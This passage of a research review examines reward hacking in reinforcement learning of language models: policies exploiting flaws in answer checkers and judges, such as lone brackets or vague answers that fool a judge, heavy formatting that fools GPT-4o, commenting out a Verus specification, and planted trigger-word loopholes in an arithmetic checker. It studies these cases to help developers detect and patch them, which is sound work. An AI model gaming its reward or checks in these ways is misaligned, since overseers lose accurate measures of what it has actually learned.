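Huang and colleagues later tested 13 such patterns on many judges. Fine-tuning made their judge accept lone symbols more often (29.5% of the time, up from 23.6%) but random strings less often (10.6%, down from 20.8%). But the policy used random strings against the fine-tuned judge and not the original, so acceptance rates alone don't predict which flaw a policy will exploit.

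Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained a family of judges that give a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. One of them, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted only 0.4% of the attacks on average, against 18.8% for the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues put it behind Math-Verify and trained the policy again. At the seven checkpoints they list, the last at step 550, the training reward never exceeded GPT-4o's score by more than 0.004.

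The contrast between these runs makes the clean result for Math-Verify more convincing. The runs used the same policy, data and training method, and the policy did find an exploit in the trained judge. GPT-4o detected that exploit, even though GPT-4o's verdicts had helped to train the judge. If Math-Verify had a gap as easy to use as a lone bracket, this setup should have exposed it.

### How far the clean result reaches

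A less blatant gap is harder to rule out, because exploits can depend heavily on the random seed and Huang and colleagues don't report repeating any run with a different one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of another judge in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, so a single run would have had an even chance of looking safe. Even if all three runs with Math-Verify alone were clean, they would be weak evidence that the next would be too. An exploit that appears in 63% of runs would still be absent from three in a row about 5% of the time.

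The runs were also too short to rule out exploits that take longer to develop. The exploit of the fine-tuned judge took 450 iterations to appear on DeepScaleR. The runs there lasted only somewhat longer, and those on Skywork-OR1 lasted 700 steps, so an exploit that needed 1,000 steps would not have appeared in either.

The sample of 1,000 sets another limit. If someone had inspected all 1,000 responses at a checkpoint and found no exploit, its true share would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, since $0.997^{1000}\approx 0.05$. But the published comparison is between two average rewards, which is a blunter instrument. If GPT-4o is right about every answer and grades all of them,

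$$\text{training reward} - \text{true reward} = F^+ - F^-$$

where $F^+$ is the share of all responses that are wrong but accepted, and $F^-$ is the share that are correct but rejected. The two kinds of error cancel. If half of the responses are correct and Math-Verify misses 6.5% of those, as it did in the tests on DeepScaleR, then $F^-$ is about 3%. Wrong answers could earn a reward in 3% of all responses, ten times the share that inspection would catch, and the two averages would still agree. The room for hiding was probably smaller in practice, because Math-Verify rejects fewer correct answers from weaker models than from the 32B model used in the tests. And an exploit that works on most problems would not stay at 3% for long. The sort that could go unnoticed is one that works only on a few kinds of problem, or that had just begun when the run ended.

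The only grading prompt that Huang and colleagues print contains the problem, the reference answer and the extracted answer, but not the rest of the response. If they used it during training, GPT-4o would have graded the same string as Math-Verify and could not have detected that Math-Verify had extracted the wrong one, for example by falling back on an earlier box when the final answer fails to parse.

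A more serious doubt is how they calculated the second score. They describe it as the reward when "combining with GPT-4o" but don't explain how the two were combined. If GPT-4o graded only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, as the judges did in training, both scores would count every Math-Verify false positive as correct, so false positives could not create a gap between the curves. The xVerify run is weak evidence against this, because its training reward was slightly above the second score at all seven checkpoints. If GPT-4o had regraded the rejected answers, it should have accepted some correct ones and raised the second score. Perhaps it mainly rechecked the accepted answers, in which case it would have checked Math-Verify's false positives. But xVerify may have rejected very few correct answers, leaving GPT-4o little to add.

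The problems gave the policy little chance to exploit the flaws that tests have found in Math-Verify, most of which involve sets, intervals, inequalities and other complicated answers. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, many DeepScaleR answers are plain numbers from competitions. Sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in the three datasets that Xin audited, and if DeepScaleR is similar, a sample of 1,000 problems would include about one. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained on complicated answers, but they judged Math-Verify by later benchmark scores, which don't show whether a policy exploited these flaws.

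Finally, all of these runs used one 7B policy, which may have been too weak to exploit Math-Verify, whose gaps mostly require an answer that is almost right. A stronger policy could produce such answers more easily, but it would also gain less from the gaps because it would solve more problems correctly. Nobody has published a comparable experiment that shows which effect is larger.

### Policies that learned to add a box

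There is one report of a policy gaming Math-Verify. In the December 2025 revision of the xVerify paper, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, once with Math-Verify as the reward and once with xVerify. They say that Math-Verify "induces reward hacking", and their example is that the policy consistently appended \boxed{}. They don't say how often this happened, when it began, or whether the boxed answers were wrong.

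The most likely explanation is that the policy was putting its correct answers in a form Math-Verify could read. Suppose that four of eight responses are correct but only two of them put the answer in a box, and Math-Verify can't find the answer in the other two. The rewards are then two 1s and six 0s. With the sample standard deviation, each boxed correct response gets an advantage of 1.62 and each of the other six gets −0.54, including the two that are correct. Training therefore favours boxing the answer as well as getting it right. Once all four correct responses have a box, each gets an advantage of 0.94, and each of the four wrong ones gets −0.94 whether or not it has a box.

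In this example, the training reward rises from 0.25 to 0.5 although the policy has learned no mathematics. A grader that read the full responses would have given 0.5 from the start. The training reward therefore rises towards the true reward, whereas with an exploit it rises above it. Boxing the answers removes false negatives without earning any reward for wrong answers.

The training data gave the policy a strong incentive to learn this. Only a third of the 20,400 problems were mathematics. The rest came from multiple-choice tests, reading comprehension and news classification, which Math-Verify handles badly. On Chen and colleagues' test set, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.6% for mathematics, 5.9% for multiple choice and zero for classification, where it credited no correct answers. Any format that got the policy's answers accepted would therefore greatly increase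 its reward.

The results fit this reading too. The policies trained with Math-Verify scored only 0.8 points lower than those trained with xVerify, at 72.2 against 73.0 for Qwen and 60.4 against 61.2 for Llama. A policy that had learned to earn rewards for wrong answers would probably have fallen further behind, though these policies trained for only about 300 steps, fewer than the policy that exploited the fine-tuned judge. Gupta and Joshi also classify the box as a way to avoid false negatives.

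### Sixteen training results

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey is the best place to look for cases that these two papers don't cover. It includes 58 studies, 46 of which train a policy, and one table lists what happened in 16 studies where the reward contained errors. Here are the 16, sorted by the source of the error.

| Source of the error | Studies | Did a policy exploit it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
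| Random or format-dependent errors, mostly injected by the researchers | 5 | No |
| Wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes | 1 | No |
| Natural false negatives of a rule-based mathematics checker | 1 | No |
| Planted errors in a rule-based arithmetic checker, including false positives | 1 | Yes |
| Natural false positives of a judge or a model that scores reasoning steps | 4 | Yes |
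| Natural false positives of a rule-based logic checker | 1 | Yes |
| Natural false positives of unit tests for programs | 1 | No |
| Tests or evaluators that the policy could overwrite | 2 | Yes |

None of the 16 shows a policy exploiting a natural false positive of a rule-based mathematics answer checker. The experiment by Huang and colleagues is one of the four in the judges row because the judge was the part that failed. In another of those four, 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as correct.

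Most of these 16 studies could not have found such an exploit, because they injected the errors themselves or used another kind of checker. Only two left a rule-based mathematics checker's natural errors in place and studied their effect. One is by Huang and colleagues. The other measured the effect of false negatives by having a small judge recheck rejected answers, which raised the average score from 51.8 to 54.5. It does not report how often that judge accepted wrong answers, and rechecking rejected answers can't reveal wrong ones that the main checker has already accepted. Only the study by Huang and colleagues could therefore have detected the exploit, subject to the limits described above.

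The closest parallel outside mathematics is the study of unit tests, where weak tests passed some wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on separate problems barely changed. Evidently, a natural false positive can persist through a long run without the policy learning to exploit it. This probably happens when the accepted errors have too little in common, and the few false positives found in Math-Verify may be of this kind.

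The survey has limitations. Gupta and Joshi searched the research literature in English by keyword, so they could easily have missed an exploit that a developer fixed mid-project and mentioned in one line of a model's release notes. Qwen models appear in 44 of the 46 training studies, and few policies exceed 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi also point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, and that nobody has directly measured how many exploitable false positives a policy produces as it trains.

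## Developers who rewrote the reward rules after seeing exploits

Developers who notice an exploit in a policy's outputs during training can change the checker and carry on without writing a paper about it. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of such changes, listing seven ways a policy got around the early reward rules, but its checker graded logic puzzles. No developer appears to have published a comparable account for a rule-based mathematics answer checker. The closest cases involve judges, program proofs and a bug in some reward code.

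### The puzzles and the reward

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The policy reads a statement from each person and works out who is which. For example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were telling the truth, Oliver would be a knave whose statement was true, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

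A program generates these puzzles from templates and guarantees that each has exactly one solution. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on fewer than 5,000 puzzles, each involving three to seven people. They trained it for 3,600 steps with REINFORCE++, which they found more stable than GRPO.

The policy had to write its reasoning between a pair of "think" tags and then list everyone's identity between a pair of "answer" tags. The final reward was the sum of a format score and an answer score. The format score was 1 if the response followed the layout and −1 if it didn't. The answer score was 2 if every identity was right, −1.5 if any was wrong, and −2 if the program couldn't find or read the answer. A response in the right format therefore received 3 if its answer was correct and −0.5 if it was wrong.

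Answers to knights-and-knaves puzzles are much easier to check than answers to mathematics problems. The program looks for "knight" or "knave" next to each name and never has to decide whether two expressions are equal, so most of the gaps people have found in mathematics checkers can't arise.

### Seven ways round the early rules

Xie and colleagues give three examples of the rules they added. Each tag must appear exactly once and in the right order, the thinking section must contain genuine reasoning, and the conclusion must be readable and easy to extract. They don't say which exploit each rule addressed, so the pairing below is an inference.

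| What the policy did | Rule that would address it | Could a wrong answer pass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered directly, with no thinking section | Each tag once, in order | No sign of it |
| Put its reasoning inside the answer tags | Readable, extractable conclusion | No sign of it |
| Guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning | Genuine reasoning; each tag once | Yes, if the checker accepted any matching guess |
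| Added irrelevant nonsense to the answer | Readable, extractable conclusion | No sign of it |
| Gave a correct answer in a form the checker couldn't extract | Readable, extractable conclusion | No, this risks a false negative |
| Returned to thinking after giving an answer | Each tag once, in order | No sign of it |
| Repeated the question or wrote "thinking process here" | Genuine reasoning | No sign of it |

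Most of these exploits are not false positives, in which a checker accepts a wrong answer. The policy avoided the reasoning the researchers wanted, but its final answer could still be right or wrong. Repeated guessing is the most likely exception, and the paper doesn't describe how the early checker handled several guesses.

The scores help to explain why a policy might skip the reasoning. On a seven-person puzzle, a blind guess is right once in 128 attempts. If the guess comes with filler that passes the format test, its average reward under the final scores is

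$$\frac{1}{128}\times 3 - \frac{127}{128}\times 0.5 \approx -0.47$$

The untrained model solved only 2% of seven-person puzzles. With correct formatting, that success rate gives an average reward of −0.43, so at first the model would lose almost nothing by guessing. It solved 40% of three-person puzzles, which gives an average reward of 0.9, compared with −0.06 for blind guessing, so reasoning would earn more there from the start. The early rules may have used different scores, but any reward for format alone creates a similar incentive to guess on puzzles the model can't yet solve.

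The phrase "thinking process here" probably comes from the system prompt, which illustrates the layout with the placeholder "reasoning process here" between the think tags. The policy seems to have written something close to that placeholder. A program that only looked for text between the tags would have accepted it.

It is less clear how the final program detects genuine reasoning. Xie and colleagues say they enforce the format with regular expressions, which match patterns of text. These can ban a known phrase or require a minimum length, but they can't be used to check whether an argument makes sense.

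Rewarding the outward form of reasoning doesn't always lead to filler, though. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an audit of a policy whose reward gave 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, regardless of their content. On 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, the policy wrote a median of six lines. Correct responses had more lines on average than incorrect ones (6.47 against 5.51), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). This is evidence against crude padding, but the audit couldn't rule out subtler kinds.

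### Why Xie and colleagues trusted the final rules

Xie and colleagues call their final reward "nearly unhackable". They base this on their own monitoring, in which they kept reading the policy's outputs and changing the rules when they saw a new exploit. They don't report how often each exploit occurred before and after a change, and they don't describe any separate attempt to break the final rules.

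The developers also don't say when in training any of the seven exploits began. They saw the exploits under an "early" design, but "early" refers to the version of the rules, not the training step. For example, the policy could have started skipping its reasoning at step 10 or step 1,000. We therefore can't tell whether any of the seven appeared late in training.

The test results support the narrower claim that the policy learned to solve the puzzles. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, which were larger than any in training, its accuracy rose from 1% to 67%, while blind guessing would succeed about 0.4% of the time. The policy also improved on two mathematics competitions, by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC relative to its starting scores. These gains would be unlikely if the policy had mainly learned to satisfy the format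 test.

The run was also small. Each of its 3,600 steps used eight puzzles and, apparently, eight responses per puzzle, for a total of about 230,000 responses. In the run where a policy learned to answer with a lone bracket, Huang and colleagues saw the reward diverge from the second grader's score only after about 3.7 million responses. An exploit that takes that many responses to learn would not have had time to appear in the smaller run.

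Strict format rules also caused problems. Xie and colleagues tried another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which kept writing blocks of Python code that broke the required layout. They changed the prompt and penalised some formatting styles, but couldn't fully stop it.

*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reused the same reward design to train two Qwen models on these puzzles for five epochs. This suggests that other researchers found the rules usable, but the paper studied a training method, not whether a policy can get around the rules. Xie and colleagues leave open whether their own results would carry over to large-scale mathematics or programming.

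### Two accounts that give an onset

Two other developers do say roughly when an exploit appeared. Both exploits were natural, and both fooled a language model acting as judge.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on models that reason about images and text, describes pilot runs in which the model being trained gave vague answers. After more than 500 iterations, it answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some judges gave these answers high rewards, perhaps because both were true of the reference answer. A reference answer of 7, for example, is a number between 0 and 10.

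The team's final reward system relies less on judges for mathematics. The policy must put its answer between special markers, and the system compares only the marked text with the reference. It checks numerical answers using SymPy with a tolerance, which would keep a judge from accepting a vague description. For other mathematics answers, it uses exact matching or a judge, so part of the old weakness may remain. The team also recommends testing each checker on the kinds of output it will receive in training.

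These remedies are reasonable, but the report presents them as lessons from the pilot runs, not as results of a before-and-after experiment. It gives no curve for the vague answers, so we can't tell whether the policy had been improving before it began producing them.

The same report plots a different failure. In that run, a carefully tuned checker graded science and mathematics, while less carefully tuned ones graded general questions about images. The policy found shortcuts that fooled the checker for questions with several images. After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped growing, and scores on related benchmarks, including the visual mathematics test MathVista, fell sharply. An exploit in another domain can therefore make a policy worse at mathematics, and patching the mathematics checker wouldn't help.

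The second account, a developer's April 2026 post titled *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on factual questions, using GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, the policy's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The policy had learned to format its answers with headings, bullet points and bold text, a style the judge tended to accept.

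Only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer, which is about 6.4% of all responses. The policy scored 5% before the jump, so it had learned almost nothing about the questions. Testing on a separate set of questions normally helps reveal this kind of problem, but a judge marked those answers too. The developer noticed because the jump was so implausible, and might have mistaken a rise of five points for progress.

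The developer saw the problem in only one configuration. Three other models and every other mixture of rewards looked normal, so a team that tested only those would not have seen it.

### A policy that commented out the specification

*ANCORA* (2026) describes a clearer sequence of exploit, patch and rerun, though again not for a mathematics answer checker. One policy alternated between solving mathematics problems by running code and working on tasks in Verus, a tool that proves a program meets a formal specification. A policy can make the proof easier by weakening the specification, which states what the program must do.

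In the first run, a text check was supposed to confirm that the required specification was still in the file. The policy could pass by commenting out part of the specification, which left the words in place but made the compiler ignore them. This gap arose naturally, in the program-proof half of the training.

The researchers then changed the procedure so that it restored the required specification before compiling the program. This is a stronger patch than a ban on comments because it also undoes deletions and rewording. In the rerun, the policy again improved on Verus tasks, its mathematics performance held steady or improved, and fewer of its tool calls failed.

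The evidence from the rerun is limited because the researchers measured progress on the available problem pool rather than on a separate set. They also don't say when the exploit began or how often the policy used it. The rerun shows that training could continue after the patch, but it doesn't show that the new check had no gaps.

The same appendix describes a separate 300-step run on mathematics alone, with a deterministic answer checker. Accuracy on 256 MATH-500 problems rose from 22.56% to 56.84%. The researchers report no exploit, but the run was shorter than several in which policies exploited judges.

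### The Open-R1 reward that paid for every answer

Open-R1, Hugging Face's open attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, uses Math-Verify in its accuracy reward. On 12 March 2025, the user Lynnzake (2025) reported in *Fail to parse gold solution* that a training run kept printing a warning that the program couldn't parse the reference answer. The code gave every response to such a problem a reward of 1. A comment in the code said this was deliberate and meant to skip the example.

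Giving every response a reward of 1 mostly works under GRPO, because the accuracy reward then favours none of them. The policy also can't cause the failure, which depends only on the reference, so it couldn't learn to exploit the resulting false positives.

The reward curve was misleading, however. Suppose that the program can't parse 40% of the references, and that the policy solves 30% of the remaining problems. The average reward is then

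$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

so the policy appears to be almost twice as accurate as it is. The fault would also make a real exploit harder to see. If wrong answers raised the score on the remaining problems by 10 points, the curve would rise by only 6.

On 31 March, lewtun (2025) proposed in *Fix accuracy reward for math* that the checker return no reward at all when the reference answer doesn't parse, which removes those responses from the training calculation. lewtun noted that reward curves had started too high simply because the references hadn't parsed. The project adopted the change the next day, along with a more robust way to read plain references such as "6". One reviewer asked whether the team should filter out problems whose references don't parse.

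The third correction in the same change may matter more for exploits. Open-R1 had been passing Math-Verify its two arguments in the wrong order, as TorchRL had, which may have disabled the protection against copied inequalities. Unlike the parsing fault, this gap depends on what the policy writes, so a policy could have learned to exploit it. lewtun doesn't report that one did, and comparing the training curves before and after the change wouldn't show it, because the comparison combines the effects of all three corrections.

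TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, has also changed how it handles answers it can't parse. An earlier version of the *TRL documentation* describes comparing such answers as normalised text. According to *Reward Functions*, which documents version 1.3.0, the library now skips an example if its reference answer doesn't parse. Neither page mentions an exploit as the reason.

### Why developers may fix exploits without publishing them

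None of these accounts includes all the evidence needed to establish a late exploit of a rule-based mathematics checker. Such exploits may be rare, but developers also have several reasons to fix one and say little about it.

Some developers may not look for exploits because they trust the checker. Gupta and Joshi point out that PRIME, another reinforcement learning project, calls exact matching unhackable. Even *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a study of exploits, starts from the premise that checkers for mathematics and code are exact. A team that believes this has little reason to add another grader.

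Exploits are hard to document without a true reward for each response. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* notes that researchers usually don't have one, so they infer exploits from later evaluations, probes or anecdotes. The study uses access-control rules, for which a program can compute the true reward exactly. This let it measure how much true reward a policy lost when it trained on a simplified check, and it found a loss in every replication.

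A careful account of an exploit can also take a lot of compute. *Training Math Reasoning Model with Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, describes a first stage of about 4,000 steps at 120 seconds per step on 128 H100 GPUs, or roughly 17,000 GPU-hours. A team that found an exploit late in such a run would probably fix the checker and restart from an earlier checkpoint. It would have little reason to repeat the whole stage just to confirm when the exploit began.

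NVIDIA's account mentions no exploit and no change to the checker. The first stage would have produced about 4.1 million responses, so an exploit had plenty of time to develop. Training accuracy quickly rose from 65% to over 80%, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME took 1,900 steps to return to its initial level of about 55%. The 8,000-token limit on responses could explain this difference without an exploit, because the policy first had to learn to work within it. After the researchers raised the limit in later stages, the policy's AIME score reached 68%. The account doesn't name the answer checker or include a second grader's score, so a small exploit could have gone unnoticed.

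When developers fix a checker, the only record may be a line in a code repository. AReaL's history includes inclusionAI's *fix math reward verifier*, but readers can't tell from the title what was wrong or whether a policy had exploited it. Another fix listed with it corrects a reward that was always −5. A policy can't exploit a constant reward, but a reader who saw only the word "bugfix" couldn't distinguish that fault from one that a policy had been exploiting for days.

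The faults reported on public issue trackers also tend to be ones that cause trouble for users. Someone asked about Open-R1's parsing fault because it filled a log with warnings, but an exploit may not produce any.

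## Loopholes planted in an arithmetic checker

In May 2026, Egashira and colleagues published experiments in which they planted loopholes in a rule-based arithmetic checker. Policies exploited most of these loopholes during training.

### Decimal sums and an exact checker

The problems come from *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 task generators, each with its own automatic checker. Each problem has three to six terms, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The generator can produce as many problems as needed, so the policies never trained on the same one twice. The exact checker only needs to compare the number in the response's box with the correct answer.

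Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Each training step used 256 responses, four for each of 64 problems, and a full run lasted 500 steps. They set the difficulty so that both models began at roughly 20% correct and reached about 90% with the exact checker.

Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in the TRL library. Hugging Face lists five components of DAPO and notes that TRL doesn't support one of them, dynamic sampling, which filters out groups whose responses all earn the same reward. In TRL those groups stay in the batch, although they give the policy no learning signal.

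### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three types by comparing the true reward with that of a run on the exact checker. In a delay, the true reward lags behind but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then settles well below that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero.

After training, they gave each policy 500 new sums and sampled 16 responses per sum. The table shows the percentage of responses that were correct.

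| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the correct one | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
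| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did fairly little damage, roughly as *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of noisy rewards, predicts for any checker that accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones. But OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers, so calling the effect a "delay" understates it, at least within 500 steps.

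Systematic false negatives also caused delays. One faulty checker rejected correct answers if the response contained the LaTeX command that opens a displayed formula. Both policies trained with it finished within half a point of their scores with the exact checker. A harsher checker used an existing software library to detect each response's language and rejected every response in English. Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo filled its responses with repetitive English words, so the library no longer classified them as English. Unlike the rule against English, this weakness in the library had not been planted, and OLMo still had to get the sum right to exploit it.

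The checkers that accepted near misses produced plateaus. The correct answer to the sum above is 79.637. A 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6, and a 100% tolerance accepts anything from 0 to about 159.3. By about step 50, the false-positive rate was close to 1, so almost every wrong answer passed. All four responses in a typical group then received a reward of 1, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled. Dynamic sampling probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the few groups it kept would have trained the policy to avoid only large misses.

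The policies didn't get worse, presumably because an approximately correct answer still needs mostly correct working. They learned to exploit the tolerance early, within about 12,800 responses, compared with about 3.7 million for the lone bracket.

When the trigger word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with "Certainly!" and then work through the sum much as before, usually correctly. When it was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output. In one example it gave −33.054 for the sum whose answer is 79.637. Both policies learned a whole way of answering in which the trigger word was common, rather than adding the word to an otherwise unchanged response.

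Even the plateaus reflect less learning than they seem to. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, from 1 to 0.6 raises the untrained Qwen model's accuracy on the sums from 20.6% to 53.3%. The 64.3% it reached when trained with the "Certainly" loophole is only 11 points above that. But the model trained with the loophole solved 90.0% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with the exact checker. The exploit seems to have stopped training from making Qwen reliable without reducing its ability to solve the sums.

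### Why one word stalled training and another ruined it

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They compute every response's advantage using the exact checker, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger. If $S_t$ is the set of responses containing trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ gets from the exact checker, then

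$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Suppose one of four responses to a sum is correct. With the sample standard deviation, the exact checker gives the correct response an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. If "Certainly" appears in the correct response and one wrong response, its conditional advantage is (1.5 − 0.5)/2, or 0.5. If "python" appears only in two wrong responses, its conditional advantage is −0.5. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group.

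The faulty checker ignores this difference and gives a reward of 1 for either word. Suppose one response in a group of four contains "python" and the other three work through the sum honestly but make a mistake. The "python" response gets an advantage of 1.5 and each honest attempt gets −0.5, so training discourages the working that the policy needs in order to improve. At the start, the policy solves about 20% of the sums, so honest working gets an average reward of 0.2, while "python" gets 1 every time. "Certainly" gets the same reward as "python", but a response that begins with it can still contain the working.

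The trigger's initial frequency matters too. To study both factors, Egashira and colleagues sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model and picked three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They used about 60 of these phrases as triggers, one per OLMo run. Four examples show the range of outcomes.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
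| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | To solve the sum without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt without answering |

Phrases that accompanied correct working spread even when they were fairly rare, and training then plateaued. Phrases that accompanied wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common and tended to disappear if they were rare. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage, but "reason step by" was about twice as frequent and also appears in the prompt.

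The four examples don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary, which is that the drop in accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The product is about −0.008 for "let me verify", which did no harm, and about +0.011 for "add the first", which lowered accuracy considerably. The two factors have to be read separately, because a positive conditional advantage leads to a plateau and a negative one leads to either collapse or little change.

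The line between phrases that lead to collapse and phrases that have no effect is also uncertain. Each phrase was run only once, for at most 300 steps, and 18 of the runs hit a four-hour time limit before that. With another seed, "let me verify" might have taken over. The main results are firmer, because Egashira and colleagues repeated them with three seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, and saw broadly the same pattern each time.

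### A checker with fewer errors can do more harm

A developer who ranked these checkers by their error rates before training would have got the order wrong. The checker that accepted a random 50% of wrong answers left OLMo at 87.4%. The one that accepted responses containing "reason step by" left it with a true reward of 0.02, even though only 12.8% of responses contained the phrase at first.

The gap between the checker's acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses starts at 0.5 for the random fault and roughly 0.87 for the phrase, so the phrase looks milder at first. Its gap falls towards zero as more responses include the phrase, and *Rate or Fate?* itself predicts no learning when the gap is zero.

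The comparison is even cleaner for tolerance, where Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the correct answer or only those below it. The one-sided checker accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, yet the results were worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. This is plausible because, with a two-sided range, the correct answer is the safest target, since a small error in either direction still passes. If only overestimates pass, a slightly higher target is safer.

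The damage a tolerance does also depends on the policy. When Egashira and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, every tolerance they tried led to collapse except the smallest, 0.0001, which led to a plateau. That tolerance occurs naturally in the cascade that Xin audited and in AReaL's grader, so this result comes closest to showing that a naturally occurring tolerance can hold a policy back. However, decimal sums make this tolerance unusually easy to exploit. For an answer of 1,043.9201, it allows an error of about 0.1, so most of the decimals can be wrong.

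A loophole that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When the checker accepted "python" responses 80% of the time, neither policy collapsed permanently. Qwen's true reward fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither policy exploited the word, and training was close to normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but the conditional advantage comes from the exact checker and doesn't depend on how often the loophole works. A simpler explanation is that solving sums honestly eventually gets more reward. At the 80% setting, a "python" response gets 0.8 on average, and a policy that solves 85% of sums honestly gets more than that. If this is right, a patch that catches only some uses of an exploit could still be useful, provided the policy can learn to solve the problems.

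One fault can also mask another. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" loophole with the rule that rejected English, and the rejection took precedence when both applied. Qwen answered in Chinese, so it did not need the loophole, and its training was only delayed. Removing the language rule, though seemingly an obvious improvement, would have left the "Certainly" loophole, which held Qwen at 64.3% on its own. OLMo collapsed completely under the same combination.

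### Using the exact grader on some of the steps

Egashira and colleagues then tried replacing the faulty checker with the exact one on some training steps, a remedy that requires no knowledge of the loophole. For the faults that caused plateaus, using the exact checker on one step in ten turned most of the plateau into a delay. For "python", the same proportion slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required the exact checker on one step in two.

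In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, and the false-positive rate still rose to 1, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct working. Every response on the faulty steps then scored 1, so the policy learned only from the exact steps. This explains why the result resembles a slow version of normal training.

Collapse is harder to reverse because the exact grader also needs some correct responses to work with. If a policy solves 0.6% of sums, as Qwen did after its "python" run, the chance that a group of four contains a correct response is

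$$1 - 0.994^4 \approx 2.4\%$$

Only one or two of the 64 groups in each step would have anything to reinforce, and the rest would provide no training signal. Exact grading therefore helps far more before a collapse than after it.

In real mathematics training, the remedy would be expensive. An exact grader for decimal sums takes very little compute, but harder answers would need a strong judge or a person, which Gupta and Joshi estimate would be required on 10% to 50% of the steps. A judge may also have gaps of its own. The persistent trigger is another problem, because a policy could score well on its true reward while relying on the gap in nearly every response, and its progress would stall as soon as the exact grader was removed.

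### How far planted triggers resemble natural gaps

These experiments are good evidence of what happens once a policy has found an exploit, but much weaker evidence of how long it takes to find one, because the triggers were so easy to reach. Egashira and colleagues chose phrases that appeared in at least 5% of the untrained model's responses, or about 13 of the 256 responses in each step. When Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 kinds of response known to fool judges, they found only 19 such responses among 174,760, or about one in 9,200. At 256 responses per step, a pattern that rare would appear about once every 36 steps.

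Harder triggers had weaker effects. The instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the loophole triggered by that word had no effect, even though it stayed open for the whole run. Another faulty checker accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range. In most runs with this checker, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 and training was only delayed. The most damaging range was around 300 tokens, close to the length responses reached under the exact checker.

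In other work too, a program can find exploits quickly because of how the experiment was set up. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) planted faults in a toy arithmetic checker, including a loose tolerance. A search program, with no language model involved, then chose from a fixed pool of response templates that already contained the exploits. It found one within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

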